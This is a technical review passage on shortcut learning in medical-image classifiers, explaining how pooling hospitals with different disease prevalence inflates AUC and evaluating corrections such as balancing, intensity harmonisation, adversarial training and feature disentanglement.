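The size of the shortcut in a pooled test set is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of all positive images that come from the high-prevalence source and *b* the share of all negative images that come from it. A scorer that knows only the source ranks every image from that source above every image from the other. It ranks a pair correctly if the positive image comes from the high-prevalence source and the negative one does not, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). Pairs from the same source are ties and count as half, so

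AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

Mount Sinai contributed 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images and 27,881 of the 138,648 negative ones, so *a* is 0.915 and *b* is 0.201. With these full counts, the formula gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues scored each image in their test split by the prevalence in its hospital's training data and measured an AUC of 0.861. Many real classifiers have a lower AUC than this on patients from a single hospital.

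How well the source alone predicts the diagnosis depends on the sizes of the sources as well as their prevalences. In the pneumothorax images that Compton and colleagues took from Alicante and Stanford, the odds of pneumothorax differ about 33-fold between the two sources, similar to the gap between Mount Sinai and the NIH. But Stanford supplied most of the negative images (*b* is about 0.65, using their rounded counts) as well as nearly all the positive ones (*a* is about 0.98), so the source alone gives an AUC of only 0.67.

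### The three-hospital study

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal radiographs, including 3,807 from Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both together. At these two hospitals, they assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia classifiers externally. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

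| Training images | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests merged | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network reached 0.931, the best figure in the table, only when patients from the two hospitals were ranked in one list. Within each hospital, it ranked patients about as well as it had without pooling. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 without pooling, and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.750.

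This happens because about 73% of the pairs on that list match a diseased patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy patient from the NIH, and only about a quarter come from a single hospital. Suppose a scorer ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients and, within each hospital, ranked them exactly as well as the pooled network did. Based on the full counts, its AUC on the merged list would be 0.929, almost the same as the reported 0.931. The reported figure is therefore not evidence that the network detects pneumonia better than the two lower figures suggest. The match does not prove that the network sorted patients by hospital, however, since Mount Sinai's patients may also have had more obvious pneumonia.

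Merging the test sets raised the AUC even for networks trained at one hospital. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 and 0.717 on the two separate test sets and 0.862 on the merged one. A hospital that is given a single AUC for several sites should therefore ask for the AUC at each site, whether or not the developer pooled the training data.

The specificities show the same pattern. For a hypothetical screening program, Zech and colleagues set each threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. The pooled network then correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the merged test, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at the NIH and 23% in Indiana. They chose each threshold using that test set's labels, so a new hospital that kept the developer's threshold could do worse.

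The pooled network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is the highest Indiana figure in the table, which accounts of the study often miss. The networks trained at one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. Accounts usually stress the statistically significant fall from 0.931 on the merged test, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the merged test contains the easy pairs from different hospitals and the Indiana test does not. The pooled network scored 0.805 and 0.733 on single hospitals, so by that comparison it lost nothing in Indiana.

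That does not establish that pooling helped, because Indiana had only 39 positive images and the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH network. People also labelled the Indiana images by reading the reports, while software labelled the others, so cleaner labels may have raised all three Indiana AUCs. The natural data show that a pooled AUC can mislead, but not whether the shortcut did any harm in Indiana.

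### How a network recognises the hospital

The derivation assumed that an image's source can be identified from the image itself. Zech and colleagues tested this by training a network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. Rafferty and Rajan later trained a network to distinguish images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Its performance was also nearly perfect, compared with a chance level of 25%. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) gave several network designs the same task, known as "Name That Dataset" in research on everyday photographs.

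One obvious clue to the source was the laterality token, a small metal marker that a technician places in the corner of the field to show the patient's left or right side. The tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the source without them. Zech and colleagues divided its final layer into a grid of 49 positions and calculated what each position alone would predict. On average over 100 NIH images, 35.7 of the 49 positions identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The positions are not independent clues, because each draws on a wide area of the image, but the result still suggests that covering the tokens would not hide the source. Zech and colleagues point to subtle differences in acquisition, processing or compression as possible causes.

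The problem persists when a model is trained at a single hospital. Mount Sinai took portable radiographs on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network correctly identified the source of all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues found the reason only when they inspected the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The emergency images were stored with inverted colors, so that air appeared white, and carried distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, but the odds were only 1.4 times as high. Location within the hospital is therefore a much weaker shortcut for predicting pneumonia than the difference between hospitals.

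These tests show that the images contain information that identifies the hospital, but they cannot show that a pneumonia classifier uses it, because the network they tested was trained only to identify hospitals.

### Changing the prevalence and nothing else

To test whether prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and men and women had equal rates. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The source-only column below comes from the formula above and assumes that the test data have the same proportions as the whole cohort.

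| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Source-only AUC (calculated) | AUC, merged test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal prevalence, the network performed about as well in Indiana as in the merged test. As the prevalences moved apart, in either direction, the merged AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. Because the hospitals and the number of patients stayed the same, this is much better evidence that networks exploit differences in prevalence than the natural data provide. The effect also appeared when the NIH was the high-prevalence hospital, so it does not depend on some peculiarity of Mount Sinai's images.

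The rise in the merged AUC is well established, but the fall in the Indiana AUC is less certain. The reported significance tests compare the merged and Indiana results within each cohort, and that gap could widen because the merged AUC rose, even if the Indiana AUC stayed the same. The Indiana intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort with nearly all its cases at Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The consistent pattern across five cohorts makes a real fall plausible, though all five Indiana figures depend on the same 39 positive images.

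The network trained on the balanced cohort also scored lower in Indiana (0.732) than the network trained on the full, very unbalanced pool (0.815). The full pool contained almost 16,000 positive images, while each cohort had about 1,000 cases. The benefit of more pneumonia examples may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut, so balancing the hospitals by discarding images can worsen performance.

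In a real pool, the source term can reflect labelling as well as disease. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, many too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think that both the patients and the labels contributed to Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate. A network trained on this pool learns each hospital's labelling practices and prevalence, and neither would apply to a third hospital.

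### When one collection supplies all the positive cases

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few radiographs of infected patients and many older ones of other patients. They often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. In the formula, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, so a scorer that uses only the source has a perfect AUC. Joseph Janizek, who audited such classifiers, calls this worst-case confounding. He told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that it allows a system to "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

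Once the network recognises the source, learning to use the lungs does not improve its training performance further. Methods that remove source information from the network do not solve this problem, because source and label are the same information, so removing all trace of the source would also remove the signs of disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the common design with two datasets. Dataset I combined ChestX-ray14 with GitHub-COVID, which contains 408 radiographs gathered from scientific publications and websites. Dataset II was meant to be a better case because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, Valencia, and from one research team. PadChest supplied the 96,270 negative images and BIMCV-COVID-19+ the 1,596 positive ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121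 networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on unseen images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, they lost roughly half of their performance or more. Taking both classes from one region did not prevent the loss. BIMCV-COVID-19+ covered more hospitals and a later period than PadChest, so the source still separated the classes perfectly.

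Performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, and the team tested several. A simpler convolutional network and a logistic regression on fixed features had the same gap, which is evidence against excess complexity as the cause. The two datasets also define a positive case differently. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks make a shortcut more likely, but a network that uses real signs of disease could also do worse on images that were processed differently. Direct evidence of a shortcut required finding the cues and changing them.

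### How DeGrave and colleagues found the cues

The team first used saliency maps, heatmaps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the image corners, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

They then trained generative adversarial networks to redraw negative radiographs as positive ones and the reverse. One network learns to edit images while another learns to distinguish the edited images from real ones. The edits changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class, so the edits included features that the classifiers used. Because the lungs, markers and borders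 were edited together, this result cannot show which of those changes affected the classification.

To separate the cues, DeGrave and colleagues manually swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect on the negative image. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a larger drop than any random patch produced, but the classifier still gave it a probability of about 99%.

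They also suspected that the classifier used the position of the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised its log odds by about 6.5. That multiplied the odds by several hundred, but the final probability was still below 1%.

The study's strongest evidence comes from editing a medically irrelevant part of an image and measuring the effect on the score. Markers and positioning can change the score substantially. The numbers come from individual images, so they do not measure how often a marker alone determines the answer.

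Even good external performance would not have shown that the classifiers were detecting COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at the training hospitals. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. Any of these could improve a classifier's performance on external images without helping it detect disease. The team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is reasonable, since about half the performance disappeared on external images and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts, but no experiment measured how much.

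It is unclear how many patients such classifiers affected. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but he did not know whether they used it for care or only for research.

### Cropping the image to the lungs

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove the markers and borders that can reveal an image's source when they trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They used software to find the lungs and cropped each image to a rectangle around them. They also avoided confusing age with disease. In many earlier studies, the comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients averaged more than 40 years old, so a network could have separated the classes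 by chest size.

One network was trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on unseen images from those two sources but 0.38 on images from other sources. In most pairs of a COVID-19 image and another pneumonia image there, it gave the COVID-19 image the lower score. The source term could explain this if COVID-19 images from elsewhere look more like the NIH's than Hannover's, and other pneumonia images look more like Hannover's. It would then raise the scores of patients without COVID-19. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also read the result as a sign that the network relied on the source.

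Another network was trained on PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, the same Spanish pair that DeGrave and colleagues had used, and scored 0.96 on its own sources and 0.63 on others. Because its sources were more similar, this network may have relied more on real signs of disease, but it still lost most of its performance on other sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues caution that they had too few sources, and too little information about earlier processing, to attribute the whole gap to the source. Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs also leaves the heart and spine in view, and it does not remove differences in contrast or compression.

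In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the source of 2,678 radiographs, using either the full images or only the area within the outline of the lungs. The F1 score fell from 0.93 on full images to 0.78 on the lungs alone, but the lung-only score was still 0.91 for the largest source, a collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The F1 score for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83, which suggests that the full-image networks had used something outside the lungs.

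The information about source that remained in the lungs may come from the disease as well as the scanner. Most of the COVID-19 images came from one collection and most of the normal images from the RSNA, so a network that recognises COVID-19 can often predict the source. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects. They also trained on COVID-19 images from some collections and tested on COVID-19 images from others, again with only the lungs visible, and reached an AUC of 0.9. This is the most encouraging result among these studies, and it suggests that some signs of the disease carry over between collections. However, RSNA images served as negatives in both training and testing, so a network could still have improved its score by learning to recognise them.

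In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend fixing the data first, by having each institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. That would rule out worst-case confounding, but a hospital should still ask how many of each every institution supplied. Mount Sinai and the NIH each supplied more than a thousand positive images and many more negative ones, yet predicting the diagnosis from the source alone still gave an AUC of 0.86.

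## When adding sources helps, when it harms, and what can correct it

Adding a second hospital to a training pool gives a network more patients to learn from. If the disease is more common at one hospital than at the other, the network can also learn a shortcut, using signs of which hospital an image came from to predict the disease. Most pools have both effects, so a developer needs to know which is larger and whether any correction removes the shortcut while keeping the benefit of the extra patients.

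### The case for pooling

A hospital with few positive cases can benefit most from pooling. When Compton and colleagues added a second collection of chest radiographs to a first, worst-group accuracy improved in 61 of 108 comparisons. It improved in almost every comparison for cardiomegaly.

The variety of sources matters too, because a network trained on images from one kind of machine can fail on images from others. Garrucho and colleagues trained eight networks to find masses in mammograms from Hologic machines. They scored each network by the area under a curve that plots the share of masses found against the number of false alarms per image, which differs from the usual AUC. Faster R-CNN scored 0.84 on unseen Hologic images but 0.32 on images from Philips machines in the same British database. The most robust of the eight scored 0.91 on the Hologic images and 0.74 on the Philips images.

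A new hospital may also see forms of a disease that are rare at the first one. Fewer than 1% of the Hologic masses measured under 5 mm, compared with 15% in a Portuguese collection. An improved version of the best program missed most of these small masses in the Portuguese images. After Garrucho and colleagues continued its training on a fifth of those images, the program found most of the small masses it had missed, and its score rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

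These mammography experiments show what a single source lacks, but none of them tested a model trained on pooled sources. Garrucho and colleagues cite direct evidence from a large MRI study, in which Mårtensson and colleagues concluded that training on a wider range of scanners and protocols improved performance on unfamiliar images. The pooled pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues also had the highest AUC on the Indiana data, although that test had only 39 positive images.

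Developers can also use pooled images to pretrain a network before it learns any diagnosis. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started from Mammo-CLIP, an encoder pretrained on mammograms, and reached an AUC of 0.737 on screening images from Newfoundland. They cite earlier networks without such pretraining that reached at most 0.62 on the same collection. The two studies differ in other ways, so pretraining may not explain the whole gain. More data also does not guarantee protection from shortcuts. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, cite evidence that merging data from different hospitals can create strong correlations between source and label even in very large datasets.

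### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues ran the largest direct test of pooling on chest radiographs, using ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They used nine labels (seven findings, "any of these findings" and "no finding"). For each label, they trained one DenseNet-121 on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They tested both networks on unseen patients from both hospitals. Four starting collections, three possible additions and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

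The test favoured pooling, because the second network had trained on images from both hospitals in the test and the first on images from only one. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 comparisons, or 43%. It fell in 51% of comparisons when Compton and colleagues cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, which suggests that some of the benefit of pooling comes from having more images.

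Compton and colleagues divided the test patients into two groups to find out whether the source was responsible. Suppose the disease is more common at Hospital A than at Hospital B. A rule that calls everyone at A diseased and everyone at B healthy correctly classifies A's diseased patients and B's healthy patients, whom the researchers call the shortcut group. It misclassifies A's healthy patients and B's diseased patients, the leftover group. A network that begins to use the source should become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group. Better recognition of the disease should not reduce accuracy on either group.

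In 37 of the 47 comparisons where pooling was harmful, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. In 44 of the 47, the patients classified least accurately were in the leftover group. These results are stronger evidence than a source-prediction test because they come from the networks' predictions of disease.

However, a network can use the source without becoming worse at recognising the disease. Suppose that 20% of patients at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B have the disease, and that lung findings alone give an AUC of 0.80 at each. As in the earlier example, the log likelihood ratios are normally distributed with equal variance. A network trained only at A has a prevalence of 20% built into its predictions at both hospitals. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects 28% of the diseased patients at either hospital. A pooled network that recognises the source and applies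 each hospital's prevalence still detects 28% at A but only 0.4% at B.

Worst-group accuracy fell from 28% to 0.4%, but the pooled network ranks each hospital's patients in the same order as before, and its scores are better calibrated. Lowering the threshold at B to about 0.075 would restore sensitivity there to 28%. Some of the losses that Compton and colleagues measured may be of this kind, and a new local threshold could reverse them.

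The effect of pooling also depended on each finding's prevalence at the added hospital. For most findings, the lower the prevalence was relative to the original hospital, the more worst-group accuracy fell. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the ratio of the two prevalences had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes.

Prevalence was not the only influence, because the rates of both cardiomegaly and pneumonia varied widely between the collections, but pneumonia classification seldom improved with a second source and often got much worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise than pneumonia, so a network has less to gain from relying on an image's source. They also mention differences in labelling as a possible factor, but do not claim to have found the cause.

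### Deciding whether a source is worth adding

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the decision as a trade-off between the size of the training set and its similarity to the patients who matter. An invented formula illustrates it. Suppose the error rate at a hospital is

0.10 + 2/√*n* + *d*

where *n* is the number of training patients and *d* is the average distance between them and the hospital's own patients. A hospital with 400 patients of its own has an error rate of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0, or 20%. If it adds 3,600 patients at a distance of 0.05, the second term falls to 0.032 and *d* rises to 0.045, for an error rate of about 18%. If the added patients are at a distance of 0.15, the error rate rises to about 27%.

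A hospital with 10,000 patients of its own starts with an error rate of 12%. Adding the 3,600 patients at a distance of 0.05 would raise that rate to 13%, so a source that helps a small hospital can harm a large one.

Shen and colleagues prove a condition under which a new source makes the pool less similar to the test patients. They measure distance, δ, with an f-divergence, a type of measure for which the distance of a mixture is never greater than the weighted average of the distances of its parts. Let *c* be the gap between that average and the mixture's actual distance. If the enlarged pool has *n* patients, of whom *n*ₖ come from the new source, the pool has moved away from the test patients, or at least come no closer, whenever

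δ(new source) ≥ δ(enlarged pool) + *cn*/*n*ₖ

The new source must be further from the test patients than the enlarged pool is, and the required margin grows as the new source's share of the pool shrinks. A greater distance raises an upper limit on the error, as the divergence *D* does in the earlier bound, but the actual error may still fall.

In one study, researchers trained models to predict death in intensive care, using records from 1,500 patients at each of 12 American hospitals. The effect of adding another hospital's records depended on which hospital received them. With a logistic regression, adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

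To choose sources in advance, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the records of two hospitals and used its average confidence as a measure of the distance between them. For hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. But over all pairs of hospitals, the distance correlated at only −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model moved from one hospital to the other, explaining about 9% of the variation. At hospital 443, adding data from even the three furthest hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

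This measure would probably be less useful for radiographs. Compton and colleagues could identify the source of an image almost perfectly from the features of networks trained only to detect disease, even among hospitals absent from training. If a classifier can separate every pair of hospitals with near certainty, every pair appears about equally distant. A developer would then learn more by training two small models, one with the candidate source and one without it, and testing both at the hospital in question.

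### Adding only positive cases

Adding abnormal cases from other sources seems most attractive when a disease is rare. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested this with a Newfoundland collection of 5,997 screening exams, of which only 149 had findings suspicious enough to recall the patient. They added abnormal cases from two public collections, CMMD (digital mammograms from China) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned films). All the normal exams still came from Newfoundland.

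The Mammo-CLIP encoder stayed frozen, and only a linear head was trained. In the table, the mixed test adds abnormal images from the external collections to the Newfoundland test images.

| Training images | AUC, Newfoundland test | AUC, mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | – |
| With abnormal cases from CMMD | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| With abnormal cases from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.651 |
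| With both | 0.620 | 0.648 |

Each addition made the network worse at ranking Newfoundland's own patients. At the original threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, with little change in specificity. The differences in AUC were statistically significant, but the test treated the four views in each exam as independent, which overstates the evidence. Also, only about 30 of the 149 exams in the test set were suspicious.

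Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the sources. They trained a head on the same frozen features to predict each image's source, and it reached an AUC of 0.9998. They argue that because every external training image was abnormal, the added cases pushed the network towards detecting the source rather than the disease.

The mixed tests fit that explanation poorly. By the earlier formula, a classifier that used only the source would have an AUC of (1 + *a*)/2, where *a* is the external share of the positive images. That AUC is 0.75 if half of the positive images are external, and higher if more are. The trained networks reached only about 0.65, so they can't have relied mainly on the source. Adding the same source term to every Newfoundland patient's score also can't change how those patients rank against each other.

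Other explanations are possible. Each training batch contained 20 positive images, and by a rough count only three of them would still have come from Newfoundland after CMMD was added. The external cases were biopsied lesions, many of them obvious, whereas the Newfoundland test required detecting subtle findings that would lead to a recall. A head fitted mostly to the external cases may rank subtle findings badly even without a shortcut.

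The frozen encoder also limits the result. Extra positive cases can help a network learn better features, but here the network could only reweight features it already had. The study is good evidence against adding abnormal cases alone to this kind of model. It does not test a network that fine-tunes its encoder, or the addition of a complete external source with its own normal exams, which neither public collection contains.

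### Balancing the prevalence

The most direct correction is to make the disease equally common at every source in the pool, so that the source alone no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues did this by keeping all the images from the hospital with the higher prevalence and discarding randomly chosen negative images from the other hospital until the two prevalences matched.

Matching disease rates across sources can require discarding most of a dataset. To match the 9.25% rate of pneumothorax in the Stanford images, a developer would have to cut PadChest from about 100,000 images to roughly 3,400. Pneumonia rates are closer, at 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 4.8% in PadChest, so matching them would remove less than a third of PadChest's images.

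Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, but only 33 of those balanced pools did better than the single hospital. Where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded useful images. Overall, balanced pools did worse than a single hospital in 27% of comparisons, and unbalanced pools did worse in 43%. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, the figure for balanced pools was 16%. Balancing helped most when the two prevalences were far apart.

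Developers can balance the data without discarding images by giving more weight to the rarer combinations of source and label, or by showing those images to the network more often. Compton and colleagues did not test this, but they cite research in which reweighting performed about as well as discarding. No version of balancing works if a source supplies only positive cases, as in Newfoundland, because that source has no negative images to keep or repeat.

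Even when disease prevalence is the same at every hospital, a network may need to recognise an image's source to classify it correctly. Suppose disease raises the brightness of the lungs by two units, and Hospital A's processing adds two units to every image while Hospital B's adds none. Healthy lungs then measure 0 at B and 2 at A, while diseased lungs measure 2 at B and 4 at A. A reading of 2 indicates disease at B but health at A, so the network has to recognise the source to interpret it. At a third hospital, whose processing adds one unit, healthy lungs measure 1 and diseased lungs measure 3, so neither interpretation applies.

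Compton and colleagues explain the failures of balancing with a theoretical result. Balancing removes the overall association between source and label, but the two can still be associated among images that look alike. According to the theory, this remaining association can do harm when the image does not fully reveal its source. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The networks' features for that finding were also the least informative about the source, identifying it with 93% accuracy instead of 99%. This is only weak support for the theory because it rests on one finding out of nine.

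A developer also has to choose which groups to balance. Even when two hospitals have equal prevalence, the disease can be more common on some machines within them than on others, as the example of Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department shows. Balancing also changes the overall prevalence in the training data, so the scores need the correction for prevalence before anyone reads them as probabilities.

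### Matching the brightness of images

Harmonisation adjusts the images themselves. Garrucho and colleagues used intensity scale standardisation, which aims to give the same tissue a similar brightness on every machine. The method records a set of landmarks along the distribution of brightness values in the training images. It then finds the same landmarks in each new image and stretches or compresses the values between them to fit. For example, if two neighbouring landmarks are at 400 and 800 in a new image but were recorded at 500 and 900, a pixel with a value of 600 becomes 700.

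They applied the method to their most robust program, which they had trained on Hologic images alone.

| Test images | Score without standardisation | Score with standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hologic (training source) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Siemens | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GE | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Philips | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| INbreast, Portugal | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| BCDR, Portugal | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The average rose from 0.79 to 0.86, the largest gain from any single technique added to the program. Since the program and the test images stayed the same, much of the original loss on GE, Philips and INbreast images must have come from differences in brightness and contrast. This is good evidence that harmonisation can correct an acquisition shift, but the experiment did not test whether harmonisation removes a shortcut learned in pooled training.

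Adjusting the brightness did not improve results on BCDR, the Portuguese collection with many masses under 5 mm. More than half of its masses are benign, compared with 9% in the training set, and changing the brightness can't supply examples of lesions that the network has rarely seen. Further training on local images did help on BCDR, but it slightly lowered the network's score on Siemens, GE and Philips images, which Garrucho and colleagues regard as a risk of retraining on small datasets.

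Matching brightness also leaves other traces of the source. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues processed every mammogram the same way and scaled its pixel values to run from 0 to 1, yet the source remained almost perfectly recognisable. Their scaling was simpler than landmark matching, but neither method removes differences in grain, sharpness or noise. Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each chest radiograph, and it could still distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy.

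Harmonisation could also remove evidence of disease. Extensive pneumonia makes much of a radiograph whiter, and a method that forces every image towards the same brightness distribution may reduce that difference. Developers should therefore check accuracy on severe cases as well as average accuracy.

### Training the network to hide the source

Adversarial training targets the network's features, regardless of what physically produced the source information in them. Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets*, built a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each radiograph into a list of numbers. A disease classifier uses that list to predict pneumonia or consolidation, and a discriminator uses it to predict the source.

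Training adjusts the discriminator to recognise the source as well as it can. At the same time, it adjusts the extractor and the disease classifier to minimise

*L*(disease) − λ*L*(source)

where each *L* is a cross-entropy loss and λ sets the importance of hiding the source. Because of the minus sign, the extractor is rewarded when the discriminator does badly. If the process succeeds, the features still predict disease but the discriminator can do no better than guess the source.

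Ghimire and colleagues used the NIH, MIMIC and Stanford collections and images from Deccan Hospital in India. They trained on three sources at a time and kept the fourth for external testing. The table gives the AUC.

| Source left out | Internal, ordinary | Internal, adversarial | External, ordinary | External, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
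| NIH | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Deccan | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The external AUC rose in three of the four tests, by 0.03 to 0.05. The Deccan test contained only 12 positive images, so its rise of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Garrucho and colleagues also cite a later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which none of eight techniques meant to improve performance at new sites produced a significant gain on chest radiographs. Adversarial training may help, but a hospital should not assume that it has.

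The method forces classification errors when the disease is more common at one source than at another. If the features have the same distribution at every source, any classifier that uses them calls the same share of patients positive everywhere. In the training data of Ghimire and colleagues, 63% of the MIMIC images and 11% of the Stanford images were positive. A classifier that calls 30% of the images positive at both sources must miss at least 33 positive cases in every 100 MIMIC images and raise at least 19 false alarms in every 100 Stanford images. Whatever share it calls positive, the error rates at the two sources add up to at least 52 percentage points.

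A network therefore cannot remove all information about the source and still classify both collections accurately. A stronger penalty makes it discard more real signs of disease, because those signs also help to predict the source. Ghimire and colleagues repeated images from the smaller sources so that the discriminator would train on equal numbers from each, but they did not equalise disease prevalence across sources.

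This conflict may explain why the internal AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.71 with the NIH left out. Some of that fall could also come from losing a shortcut, which is to predict disease from the source of the image. Based on the study's image counts, the source alone would give an AUC of about 0.72 on that merged test. But with Deccan left out, the source alone would give about 0.73, and the internal AUC rose slightly. Separate results for each hospital would help show whether the network lost cues from real signs of disease or only from the source.

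### Separating disease features from source features

Feature disentanglement keeps the unwanted information but confines it to a separate part of the features. Niu and colleagues describe it as splitting the features into a part shared across sources and a part specific to each. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, the encoder reduces each image to four numbers. One head predicts the disease from the first two, and another predicts the confounder, the misleading factor, from the last two. Training minimises the average of the two prediction losses plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers.

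The study compared three penalties. The first, distance correlation, measures how far apart every two images in a batch are, once by their disease numbers and once by their confounder numbers, and calculates how closely the two sets of distances agree. It is zero only if the disease numbers and confounder numbers are independent. The second uses an extra network to estimate mutual information, which is how much can be learned about the disease numbers from the confounder numbers, or the reverse. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the overall distribution of the disease numbers with that of the confounder numbers.

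In the main medical test, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert images, and the confounder was the patient's sex. Müller and Berens selected training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis correctly in 95% of them. They then tested the networks on images without this correlation and on images where it was reversed. They also tried to predict the patient's sex from the disease numbers, to see whether those numbers still contained the confounder. Chance accuracy for this prediction is 50%. The last column comes from a second experiment, on retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial image filter.

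| Method | AUC, no correlation | AUC, reversed | Sex predicted from disease numbers | AUC, retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
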